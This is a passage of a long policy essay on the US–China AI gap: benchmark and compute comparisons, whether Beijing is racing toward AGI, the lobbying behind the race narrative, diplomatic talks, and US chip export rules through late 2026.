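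Chinese readers may distrust CAISI because it belongs to the Commerce Department, which also writes the chip controls. But CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, and it is reassuring that its findings agree with Epoch's. In 2025 CAISI had already judged DeepSeek's models to be behind American ones, and that November it reached the same verdict on Kimi K2 Thinking, then the best Chinese model.

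Stanford University's yearly AI survey, the AI Index, gives the lead as a percentage. Its 2025 edition used Arena's ratings. The 2026 edition called the gap "effectively closed", according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). The testing company Artificial Analysis instead averages about ten tests with fixed weights. Its scores for early 2026 come from *GLM-5 Scales Up*, and its April scores come from its own *Recent open weights model launches* (2026). 汪, of the Chinese technology site IT Home, reported Arena's ratings for November.

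| Date | Measure | American lead |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | Stanford | 9.3% |
| February 2025 | Stanford | 1.7% |
| February 2026 | Artificial Analysis | 3 points |
| March 2026 | Stanford | 2.7% |
| April 2026 | Artificial Analysis | 6 points |
| October 2026 | Artificial Analysis, old index | 3 points |
| October 2026 | Artificial Analysis, new index | 12 points |
| November 2026 | Arena | 2.6% |

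These figures moved roughly as Epoch's did. The gap Stanford measured was wider in March 2026 than just after R1, and the gap Artificial Analysis measured doubled between February and April. Bloomberg Intelligence, Bloomberg's research arm, found a US lead of 9% in May 2026 and 6% in June, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). The analysts attributed the drop, which came before K3, to Z.ai's GLM-5.2.

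### Why the measures disagree

Estimates from the same year put China 3%, 12 points and eight months behind, partly because companies can train for public tests. On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro looked only two months behind. It scored 97% on one set of competition mathematics problems, against 100% for GPT-5.5. On an unpublished CAISI test of translating software into another programming language, it scored 44%, against 78% for GPT-5.5.

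In October 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) rebuilt its index to give 60% of the weight to tests with private questions or hidden answers. The top model's lead over the best open-weight model grew from 3 points to 12. The rebuilt index also has harder tasks, so memorised answers may not explain the whole change.

Results for one DeepSeek model show how much the choice of test matters. Bloomberg Intelligence put the American lead at only 3% after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September. *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (杨, 2026) reported that an updated version of Flash scored 32 on the new index the next month, 45% below the leading American model's 58.

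Chinese models are also much stronger in some subjects than in others. K3 came first in Arena's ranking for building web pages, but it solved only about 39% of the hardest mathematics problems in Epoch's FrontierMath test, while the best American models solved close to 90%, according to The Decoder. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 completed an average of 17 steps in a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. In another test, of 41 software flaws, K3 never took full control of the target, while the strongest models did so for 20 of the flaws.

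scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, a blog post written just after K3's launch, compared two indexes directly. K3 was about a month and a half behind on Artificial Analysis's index and 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on Epoch's. In scaling01's view, Artificial Analysis gave too much weight to short coding problems and to tasks in which a model works as an agent, where Chinese companies had improved fastest.

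Easy tests also hide differences, because every good model scores near the top. For this reason, *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) warns against using one set of tests for all years. In November, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) described a test of expert work on which even the best scores were far below the maximum. OpenAI's best model scored 19.3%. Outside OpenAI and Anthropic, the highest score was 10.9%, by a Google model, so every Chinese model tested scored lower than that.

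Public scores also leave out models that companies hold back. Anthropic's staff could use its Mythos Preview model from 24 February 2026, but the company released nothing comparable to the public until Fable 5 in June. Chinese companies also finish models before releasing them, but scaling01 thought American safety testing took longer, which might hide another month of the American lead.

The gap between open-weight and closed models is not quite the same as the gap between Chinese and American models, though people often treat them as the same. Alibaba has kept some of its best models closed, and OpenAI has published the weights of weaker ones. The 12-point gap in October also depended on counting Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot had announced but not yet published. The gap was 26 points when counting only models whose weights people could download.

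Finally, a gap in scores doesn't show how many months one country's models are behind the other's. In Arena's November ranking, the leading American model had 1,527 points and K3, the best Chinese model, had 1,488, which put it in 22nd place. The 39-point difference means that people can be expected to prefer the American model about 56% of the time. Expressing the difference as a percentage, 2.6%, is not informative, because Arena could add 1,000 points to every rating without changing any model's chance of winning, and the percentage would fall to 1.5%.

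Epoch's figures create the opposite confusion, because the lag looks shorter in months than in points. Epoch AI found that open-weight models were four months and 8 points behind in early 2026, but American companies had needed more than eight months to gain about that many points, between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The two measures differ because new models come in jumps. One American release can pass the best Chinese model by several points in a day, and the lag in months is counted only from that day. In December, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reported that K3.1 Pro had reached the level of a closed American model within 93 days, but was still 11 to 12 points behind the best ones.

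### Compute

In November 2026, the writer Dan Wang put the American lead at six to nine months and American compute at roughly seven times China's in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. Wang gave no source for either number. The estimated lead fits CAISI's estimate and Epoch's long-run average, but is longer than the five months measured for K3.

The second is harder to check. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) found that about 75% of the capacity of the large AI computing clusters it identified was in the United States and 15% in China in March 2025, a ratio of five to one. It covered only 10 to 20% of the world's total, and Chinese owners had good reason to hide their clusters. Wang thinks the difference has grown since, so seven to one is plausible for late 2026. Gary Marcus's eight-to-one comparison of cloud companies' spending also supports a ratio of about that size.

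In January 2025, Amodei estimated that the large American AI companies each had only two or three times as many chips as DeepSeek, which suggests a smaller difference. Both estimates could be true, since America has several such companies and DeepSeek may have been unusually well supplied. For training a single model, the number of chips one company can gather in one place matters more than the national total.

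If the United States has seven times as much compute as China, Chinese companies might have to wait until the cost of training a given model falls to a seventh. At Amodei's guess of a fourfold fall each year, that would take about 17 months (log 7 / log 4 = 1.4 years). With a fivefold advantage, it would take about 14 months. The measured lag is at most half as long, so Chinese companies must be making up the rest in other ways. They can copy methods that Americans have already tested, train on American models' answers, and put a larger share of their chips into one model.

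Copying helps much less with serving users, because each answer uses chip time no matter how the company trained the model. With seven times the compute, American companies could run about seven times as many copies of an equally demanding model. Open weights partly get around China's limit, because foreign companies can run Chinese models on their own chips. China Daily reported that in early October V4.1 Flash was the most-used model on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models.

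The compute advantage may matter most for AI-assisted research. Automated researchers need chips to run, and more chips for their experiments. Seven times the compute is unlikely to make research seven times as fast, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. But even a modest acceleration would make the same lag in months a larger gap in capability. Epoch's American trend line rises by 14 points a year, so five months equal about 6 points. If the American rate of progress doubled, a Chinese company that stayed five months behind would be 12 points behind.

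Catching up may also take longer than K3's measured lag. Extending the trends of July 2026, scaling01 expected Chinese companies to match Mythos Preview in March 2027. That would be 11 months after Anthropic announced it, or about twice K3's lag.

### Which beliefs about pace were right

| Belief | Measured lag at the time | Error |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024: China is at least two years behind | 14 months | Gap overstated |
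| January 2025: China has caught up | 2 months | Gap slightly understated |
| March 2026: the gap has effectively closed | 7 to 8 months | Gap badly understated |
| Spring 2026: China is six to eight months behind | 6 to 8 months | None |
| July 2026: a matter of weeks | 5 months | Gap understated |

The belief that China was two years behind was already wrong by May 2024, but it lasted until R1's release about eight months later. The view that the two countries were level was nearly right in January 2025, but it became less accurate almost every month until the following April. Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University made both mistakes in China Daily in October 2026, saying that China had been two to three years behind before DeepSeek's breakthrough and only two to three months behind since. The second figure fits R1 but none of the later models in Epoch's series.

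In July 2026 the older view of the gap was more accurate than the one that replaced it. Axios reported that American policymakers had taken comfort in estimates that the gap was six to 12 months. Six months was right in May and about a month too high after K3 launched. Soon after the launch, Nathan Lambert cut his estimate in Interconnects to perhaps three to five months, about as large a cut as the evidence justified.

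In April 2023, Wang Xiaochuan made one of the better forecasts, guessing that matching GPT-4 and GPT-5 would take two to three years. Z.ai's GLM-5.1 became the first Chinese model to pass GPT-5 on Epoch's index in April 2026.

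## Whether China was racing toward AGI

In April 2026, the month a Chinese model first passed GPT-5 on Epoch's index, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution testified about China's aims at a House committee hearing named "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge". In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) said that Chinese policymakers were not trying to achieve AGI, but wanted a general-purpose technology that would speed up many industries and public services.

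Six weeks later the historian Niall Ferguson took a very different view, describing two "barely controlled" AI races in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (Ferguson, 2026), one among a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers. Jacob Helberg, who had said in 2024 that China was racing towards AGI, was by then an under secretary of state.

Chan and Ferguson were partly talking about different things, since Chan described a government's goal and Ferguson described the whole competition, including the companies. A government can let companies try to build AGI for profit without itself racing to build it. The American belief that most needs checking is that China's leaders had decided to reach AGI before the United States.

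### What the official plans asked for

On 25 April 2025 the Politburo held a study session on AI. At these regular meetings, the party's top officials hear a lecture and Xi Jinping then sets out policy. Xi asked for self-reliance and a strong focus on applications. He told officials to face up to the gaps in China's basic research, high-end chips and basic software, and to use the "new whole-nation system", in which the state concentrates money and talent on a priority. He also warned of unprecedented risks from AI.

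In August the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a detailed plan for "AI Plus", the programme that Premier Li Qiang had introduced the year before. *China's accelerated rise in AI power and global competition* lists its targets as more than 70% adoption of smart devices and AI agents by 2027, more than 90% by 2030, and a fully "intelligent" economy and society by 2035. Officials could meet the first two targets with the previous year's models if enough people used them. The plan also calls for stronger models and more computing power, but it does not mention AGI or superintelligence, as Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* points out.

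The five-year plan of March 2026 mentions AGI, using a Chinese term that can also mean general-purpose AI. The planners wrote that China would "explore development paths" for it. A government that had already chosen a path would probably have used a stronger verb. The planners used more urgent language about American export controls. According to Chan, they called for "extraordinary measures" to break through them, above all in chips.

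A government has more reason to race the more it thinks the winner will gain. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) calls the belief that whoever first builds sufficiently advanced AI will gain overwhelming power over everyone else the "dominance doctrine". A government that shares this belief, as Leopold Aschenbrenner does, has a strong reason to avoid coming second. In the People's Daily, by contrast, China's top economic planning body compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. How much a country gains from electricity depends much more on how widely it uses it than on who invented it.

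### Several races at once

In Chan's account, Chinese companies and officials were running several races other than the one toward AGI, in efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical machines.

The chip shortage largely drove the efficiency race. DeepSeek designed a method called sparse attention, in which a model working on a long text looks back at only the most relevant parts. Alibaba and Moonshot store model parameters in four bits each instead of the usual 16, so the same memory holds about four times as many.

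Chinese developers promote adoption mainly by giving their models away. Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and Airbnb's customer service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. In robotics, Unitree said it had built more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and local governments have helped set up laboratories where people operate robots to produce training data.

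Chan's Brookings colleague Ryan Hass also thinks that talk of a single race oversimplifies both countries' goals. In *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?*, Hass (2026) contrasts American innovation, which depends on private investment, with Chinese innovation, which follows state planning. If Hass is right, China's published plans are a fairly good guide to where its AI industry is going. But DeepSeek and Moonshot, which built two of the models that most alarmed Americans, are private companies, and neither needed a state plan to decide what to build.

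Chan's distinction between efficiency and AGI is the weakest part of the argument. In a 2024 interview, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said the company was aiming for AGI and gave this as a reason to look for designs that did more with limited resources. A company can use a more efficient method to serve customers cheaply or to train a stronger model on the same chips, and outsiders can't tell from the method which one it intends. Kimi K3, released three months after Chan testified, shows that Moonshot, at least, was still following the American approach of making models bigger.

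China's plans fit a race to adopt AI better than a race to AGI, although they show what officials want rather than what they have achieved. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* notes that surveys comparing AI use in the two countries contradict each other, so it is unclear whether China is ahead even in adoption, its stated priority.

### Money and chips

Alibaba planned to spend $53 billion over three years, or about $18 billion a year. Microsoft invested about $80 billion in AI in 2025, and according to Chan, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend a combined $650 billion in 2026. That is an average of more than $160 billion each, or nine times Alibaba's yearly figure. Z.ai, then called Zhipu, had raised about $2 billion, including the proceeds from its stock market listing, while OpenAI had received $13 billion from Microsoft alone.

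State funding is harder to compare. In January 2025 the state-owned Bank of China promised at least one trillion yuan in financing for the AI industry over five years. The main targets of a new $138 billion national venture capital fund include robots and other "embodied" AI. The money covers uses ranging from chip materials to factory robots, and neither sum is a budget for building one extremely capable model.

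Transformer's article gives more weight to the fact that the Chinese government has not pooled the country's computing power. Chinese companies have perhaps a seventh as much compute as American ones, and they divide it among many competing laboratories. A government determined to beat the best American model would have a strong reason to take chips from some of these companies and give them to one project.

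Chinese policy looks most like a race in chipmaking. Chan calls the effort to make chips domestically "Manhattan Project-like". By 2025 Chinese suppliers had nearly 41% of the domestic AI chip market, which Nvidia had dominated before 2023. SMIC and other chipmakers aim to raise their output of advanced chips from 20,000 silicon wafers a year to 100,000 within two years. A laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype of the most advanced type of chipmaking machine, which the Dutch company ASML is barred from selling to China. The prototype is probably years from commercial use.

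China's chip programme is weak evidence that it has chosen to race toward AGI. A country without enough chips would have to start with such a programme if it wanted to race, but so would a country that only wanted a safe supply. The programme matters more as preparation, since it could give a later Chinese government the means to race if it decided to.

### The case that China was racing

The best evidence that China was racing toward AGI comes from its companies. Like Liang, the leaders of Z.ai and Alibaba have said they are pursuing AGI. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, made it the company's main objective in February 2025. Amadori and colleagues list Alibaba with Meta among the established companies aiming for superintelligence. That September, Wu told Alibaba's annual technology conference that AGI was only a beginning and the final goal was a superintelligence able to improve itself.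 NBC News reported in October that some Americans had begun to notice such statements.

Beijing was at least willing to let its companies pursue such a goal. Wu runs one of China's largest companies, which suffered badly when regulators turned against it in 2020, and he would hardly have announced the goal publicly if he had expected the government to object. Xi had also met Liang and other entrepreneurs in February 2025.

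It would be inconsistent to take Sam Altman at his word about AGI and dismiss Wu. Wu had customers and shareholders to impress, and Alibaba sells the cloud computing that other companies would use to build these systems. But American executives have the same motives, and few people conclude that they don't mean what they say.

Some Chinese scientists also want AGI but expect to reach it by another route. Zhu Songchun of the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, both think that real AGI must have a body and learn from the physical world. Transformer presents this as a sign that Chinese thinking about AGI differs from Silicon Valley's. It also complicates the view that China is not racing, because if Zhu is right, or if officials believe him, state support for robots is support for AGI. Americans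 who watch only for giant data centres would miss it. A simpler explanation for the state's support is that China makes a lot of machines, has an ageing workforce and wants the work that robots can do. Nothing in the AI Plus targets suggests that officials see robots as a path to AGI.

The low spending may not be a choice either. In a debate reported by IT Brief New Zealand, Lindsay Gorman of the German Marshall Fund quoted Liang as saying that DeepSeek's problem had never been money but the bans on advanced chips. A company that cannot buy these chips will build few data centres, whatever its goals. People who doubt that China is racing toward AGI partly agree. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes China's course to both industry constraints and Beijing's priorities. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that with fewer chips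 and less capital, it would not make sense for Chinese laboratories to bet everything on scale.

The disagreement is therefore about what China would do if the chip shortage ended. If Michael Kratsios was right that Moonshot had obtained Nvidia's best chips, the company used them to build K3, a far bigger model. This suggests that Chinese companies would use more chips to build bigger models. There is no comparable evidence about what the government would do.

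### What silence about AGI can show

Beijing publishes its plans so that provinces, banks and companies know what it wants from them, and it knows that Americans read them too. In 2018, after Washington objected to the Made in China 2025 plan, Chinese officials largely stopped mentioning it in public but kept supporting the same industries. They may have learned not to announce ambitions that would alarm the United States.

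The AI Plus plan does not mention AGI, but this may be only modest evidence that China's leaders are not racing toward it. Suppose an American observer starts with a 30% belief that they are. Suppose also that a racing government would keep the goal out of its plan half the time, and that a government with no such goal would leave it out 90% of the time. The omission would then lower the observer's belief to about 19%.

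The absence of pooled compute should count for more, because a huge training centre needs power lines, cooling and many chips, and is visible in satellite images. If observers would see no such centre 20% of the time when a government was racing and 95% of the time when it was not, the observer's probability that China was racing falls from 19% to about 5%.

These figures are invented, and the second step is open to two objections. A government that hides its plans will also try to hide its data centres, so the two observations are not fully independent. And a government waiting for its chip factories to catch up would have nothing to pool yet. An observer who takes that possibility seriously should stay much closer to 19% than to 5%. The evidence that no crash programme was under way in 2026 is stronger than the evidence that Chinese leaders would never want one.

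### What Chinese officials said in 2026

On 5 June 2026, Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning answered a question about what Global Times' *AI should not be owned by major countries* (2026) called "Western media hype" over the rivalry. Mao said that AI should not belong to major countries, let alone be "dominated by contest and rivalry", and pointed to China's proposal for a world AI cooperation organisation. In the version in People's Daily's *AI not monopoly of major countries or arena of confrontation* (2026), she rejects confrontation but does not mention contest. The difference is only one of translation, but it matters because a government can compete hard and still sincerely oppose confrontation.

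In September, Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk called on AI companies to slow down developing their most advanced models, and Amodei argued that a Chinese advantage in AI would endanger American security. On 14 September the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun replied that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper good governance of AI, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). In the remarks that Xinhua published, Guo called for "open and inclusive development" and did not say whether Chinese companies should slow down too. He could have used the reply to express support for mutual restraint, but foreign ministry spokespeople rarely make new policy at a press briefing, and he may have been responding only to the criticism of China in the question.

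Later that month Xi made a state visit to Washington, and the American summary of the talks used "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". When asked about this, the Chinese Foreign Ministry said it respected the American choice of term, according to Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026). The White House was using the term for AI in general, so the exchange does not show that either government was trying to build a system far beyond human ability.

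None of these remarks dealt with the American models released that year or with China's own plans for AGI. The speakers gave up nothing by making them. A government would have been happy to make them whether it was racing toward AGI or showing restraint, so they should barely change an observer's estimate of which China was doing.

### Who spread the story of a race

Chinese plans contain little about AGI, yet Americans came to believe that China was racing to build it. *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, a paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, explains the origin of a specific version of this belief, in which China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence and turn the victory into lasting dominance. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that this story is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

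In passages that Amadori and colleagues quote, Ó hÉigeartaigh sets out the assumptions a decisive race would need, such as AI that speeds up AI research, and he finds it plausible that a leader could at some point make its advantage permanent. But he objects that Americans have attributed to China a plan based on these ideas without good evidence that China has one. He fears that this belief could become self-fulfilling.

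In April 2026 he followed this with *When the Chips Are Down*, a study co-written with Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, which examines technology companies as power brokers in the supposed race. The Transformer article, by one of the four, draws largely on the study. It traces the story from 2017 using congressional testimony, advertisements, lobbying papers and essays, and compares these with government contracts, political donations and the careers of the officials involved.

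The earliest example dates from 2017, seven years before the congressional commission asked for an American Manhattan Project. The New Yorker reported that Altman warned American intelligence officials that year of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI could match it only with billions of dollars of public money. One official later concluded that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch".

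Other companies also used the rivalry to further their own interests. In 2018, when senators questioned Mark Zuckerberg about a privacy scandal, he warned that new rules might let Chinese companies get ahead in areas such as facial recognition. Alexandr Wang of Scale AI, which prepares data for AI training, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Scale won a $249 million defence contract in 2022, and Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion. The day after Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Wang took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the president that America must win "the AI War".

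Under Joe Biden, a different group had more influence, including Eric Schmidt, RAND and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Many of its members took the arrival of AGI seriously. According to the article, several people from these circles helped design the 2022 chip controls. After ChatGPT, important officials came to believe that AGI might arrive soon and suddenly, and that whoever had it first would gain a lasting advantage. Under Donald Trump, investors and executives who wanted fewer rules and more exports gained influence.

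This kind of evidence is good for showing who told the story, when, and what they stood to gain, but much weaker for showing whether the story changed any decision. The Pentagon's request for AI money rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, but its generals could also see what drones and software were doing in Ukraine, which may explain the increase. The method also starts with people who talked about China. A better measure of the companies' influence would compare decisions they lobbied on with similar decisions they did not.

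The article is not neutral either, as it acknowledges. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded RAND and the Georgetown centre, is also the main funder of Transformer, which Hashim edits, and supports the writer's residency. To its credit, the article criticises its own funder.

The full story of a race to superintelligence and permanent dominance seems to be "almost entirely" American. But the looser idea that the two countries are competing in AI came partly from China. The Chinese government set its own goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, and Zhu independently called for a national AGI programme in 2023.

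### One rival, opposite policies

The companies agreed that America had to beat China and disagreed about almost everything that followed from it.

| Who | What beating China required | What they stood to gain |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Tighter chip controls | Chinese competitors with fewer chips |
| Nvidia | Selling American chips to the world | More customers |
| OpenAI | Faster data centre construction, more government use of AI, fewer copyright limits on training data | Lower costs and more sales |
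| Scale AI and Palantir | More military spending on AI | Defence contracts |
| Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm | Defeat of SB 1047, a California bill that required safety tests | Fewer rules for the companies it owns |
| The American Edge Project, funded by Meta | No "patchwork" of state AI laws | Fewer rules for Meta |

OpenAI used the argument most thoroughly. When the White House asked for ideas for its 2025 AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its reply and used it to support every proposal. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes the reply's warning about a Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". The paper argues that once policymakers treat AI leadership as a matter of national security, they have a nearly irresistible argument against meaningful regulation.

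The clearest contrast is between Nvidia and Anthropic, which wanted opposite things from the same officials. Anthropic argued that advanced chips would let China build powerful AI first. Nvidia called the export controls "misguided" and said America wins by sharing its technology. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, took Nvidia's side and defined victory as a world that runs on American technology.

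The table fits well with the explanation that each company's interest determined its policy and the rivalry was only an excuse. But Anthropic and Sacks also disagreed about AGI. If a decisive system is a few years away, every chip sold to China brings China closer to a permanent victory. If it is not, as Sacks's colleague Sriram Krishnan believed, selling chips earns money and keeps Chinese companies dependent. People who accept the same rivalry can therefore reach opposite policies in good faith, and the rivalry alone does not justify either policy.

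### An interested party can still be right

In the spring of 2024, Alibaba's chairman said that China was two years behind, while Americans with an interest in alarming Washington said that it might catch up. Their interest was not evidence that they were wrong, and Epoch's figures show that they were closer to the truth than he was.

The other side has interests too. Nvidia loses sales when Washington becomes more afraid of China, and the Chinese government wants the chip controls lifted. If we ignored everyone with something to gain, we would have very few sources left.

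A better test is whether the person would have said the same thing if it were false. If an executive would warn of a Chinese race whether or not there was one, because the warning helps to defeat a bill, then hearing it should make us neither more nor less sceptical.

What the speaker can know also matters. American laboratories are well placed to judge China's pace because they test Chinese models, read Chinese technical papers and catch Chinese companies copying answers from American systems. Their warnings about pace in 2024 deserved more attention than they got. But this work gives them no evidence of what the Politburo wants. Altman had no obvious advantage in judging China's intent in 2017 over the intelligence officials he was briefing, and at least one of them didn't believe him.

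### How China could be drawn in

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reviewed this debate in October 2026 and concluded that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". They argue that China is not obviously talking or behaving as if it were racing, "at any rate in public", and that neither country has yet imposed the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. They cite the NBC report on Chinese talk of superintelligence as evidence to the contrary, and think that China may feel compelled to race if the American story takes hold.

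China had wanted its own chip industry for decades, but American pressure made this goal urgent. Chan says that the American controls of Trump's first term and of 2022 and 2023 "sent shockwaves" through the Chinese state and led it to put self-sufficiency first. AGI, which China's planners now say they will explore, could become urgent in the same way. Rhodium Group's *The real stakes of the AI race* describes a "snowball effect", in which harsher American measures lead a cornered China to look for leverage elsewhere, possibly over Taiwan.

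American talk of a race can also weaken the Chinese officials and scientists who favour caution. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America was at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House published its AI Action Plan, whose first line declares a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant at one meeting said this made life very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. This is a single anecdote, but it shows how American rhetoric could push Beijing toward racing without any new evidence about AI.

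An official AGI target with a date and a budget would be strong evidence that Rendall and colleagues were wrong, or that China had changed course, though a government that was racing might never publish one. An order forcing DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba to stop publishing their weights and methods would also be strong evidence, especially if their leading researchers stopped appearing at conferences at the same time. A company's own decision to close its models would be much weaker evidence, since Alibaba has already closed some of its best ones, probably to earn more from them.

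The most useful sign may be how the government divides its scarce chips. The AI Plus targets require enormous numbers of people and businesses to use AI every day, and serving them takes chip time that laboratories could use for training. A government that cares most about adoption will give the chips to cloud companies that serve users. If Beijing instead moved a large share of the country's best chips to one or two training projects, and accepted missing its 2027 target as a result, it would be putting a stronger model ahead of a public commitment.

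## Events that pointed toward restraint

American and Chinese officials held their governments' first formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, six months after Biden and Xi had agreed to them. Tarun Chhabra, who had worked on the chip controls at the White House, co-led the American delegation, and a diplomat responsible for North America led the Chinese one. The Americans wanted to discuss the dangers of advanced AI and complained that China was misusing AI. The Chinese complained about American restrictions on their industry. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second round before Biden left office.

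A Chinese official could learn from the Geneva talks only that Washington was willing to meet. Washington would have been willing even if it were racing China on AI, since a day of talks takes little effort and might reveal something about a rival.

On 16 November 2024, at their last meeting, in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published the commitment. The United States had adopted this policy in 2022, so it made no new concession. China had said much less about its nuclear procedures, so Americans probably learned more from the statement than Chinese did. But leaders have good reason to keep this decision for themselves whatever they plan for AI, and a government could keep the commitment while racing to AGI. Neither country can inspect the other's launch procedures.

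The congressional commission published its call for a Manhattan Project three days later. The report was long, so the commission's members must have settled its text before the Lima meeting, and their recommendation cannot have been a rejection of the statement.

### Chips for sale again

Chip sales could have reassured China more than talks, because they involved hardware and money. In April 2025 the Commerce Department began requiring a licence for the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China after the 2023 rule. Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter and wrote off about as much in unsold stock and orders. In July the government promised to grant licences, and in August it agreed to grant them in return for 15% of the revenue.

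Beijing was suspicious of the reversal. At the end of July the Cyberspace Administration summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security flaws in the H20, which Nvidia denied, and officials then discouraged Chinese companies from buying it. Nvidia sold about $50 million worth of H20s in the quarter to October, roughly 1% of what it had sold before the ban. On 5 November, Beijing ordered state-funded data centres to stop buying or using foreign AI chips, according to FDD's *Signaling Confidence in Its Domestic Industry, China Bans Foreign AI Chips* (2025). The order came days after Trump and Xi had met in South Korea and their governments had reached a truce over export controls.

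In December Trump made a much larger concession by allowing sales of the H200, which does arithmetic more than six times as fast as the H20. The Commerce Department put this into a rule on 13 January 2026, replacing the presumption of denial with case-by-case review. *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, explains that Trump added a 25% import tariff the next day. The chips had to pass through the United States for testing on their way from Taiwan to China, so the tariff worked as an export fee. CNAS considered the H200 significantly better than any chip China could get domestically.

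It is unclear how many chips China received. In November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee announced that it was publishing the licence records (*Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License*, 2026). Companies had asked to send 3.4 million chips to China, and the Commerce Department had approved 879,868, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). But EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reported that the entries were marked "Approved, not shipped". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke that week of "a paucity of orders" for the H200 (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

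If all the approved chips had been H200s and had reached China, they would have raised the country's total AI compute by more than 40%. ChinaTechNews' *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), a repost of a Fortune commentary, cites Epoch AI's estimate that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips by the end of 2025, about a third of China's AI compute. The 40% figure is based on that estimate and counts each H200 as one H100, because the two chips do arithmetic at the same speed.

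Demand was weak partly because Beijing discouraged purchases, and perhaps also because Chinese companies had better options. The same commentary cites an estimate that chips rented in data centres abroad supplied a quarter of China's AI compute. A company that could rent Nvidia's newest chips in Malaysia had less reason to pay a premium for an older model and displease its own government.

### Goodwill, commerce or dependence

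An American government might sell H200s to China because it does not want to hold China back, because it wants the money, or because it wants Chinese developers to keep relying on American chips. The sale alone does not show which motive is behind it, however valuable the chips are.

American officials' statements supported every reading of the H20 reversal. They connected it with trade talks in which China had agreed to resume exports of rare earths, the metals used in powerful magnets, which made the sale look like part of a bargain. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology, and that China would not get Nvidia's best products. Chinese officials reportedly found this insulting, and they had little reason to see the sale as pure goodwill after Lutnick had presented it as a way to keep China dependent.

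The US policy on selling a chip to China looks like a compromise between officials who wanted different things. The rule, printed in the Federal Register (2026), limited shipments to China to half the number shipped to American customers, and the government also charged a 25% fee. Revenue cannot have been the only aim, because the cap limited sales. Nor can Chinese dependence on American chips, because the fee raised their price and made Chinese chips more attractive. Pure goodwill does not explain either condition. IST's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), a memo from a Californian security institute, describes a willingness to trade strict exclusion for "managed access". CFR, an American foreign policy institute, was harsher and called the policy strategically incoherent and unenforceable.

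Such a compromise is also easy to undo. The US government banned the H20 and then allowed it again within about three months. If a Chinese company thinks there is a 30% chance each year that Washington will cut off its supply, it should expect only a 34% chance of still being able to buy American chips after three years. It might sensibly avoid depending on them even if it believed Trump meant well.

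### The remote access rule

On 16 November 2026, as Trump was leaving for Asia to meet Xi, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' access to rented chips. It required exporters to get a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that provided "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million points on the scale used in the 2022 controls. An H100 scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 H100s would reach the threshold. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips with the same arithmetic speed, nearly three times that number.

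The department also required licences for most advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Data centres that already served large Chinese customers had 90 days to get a licence. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met.

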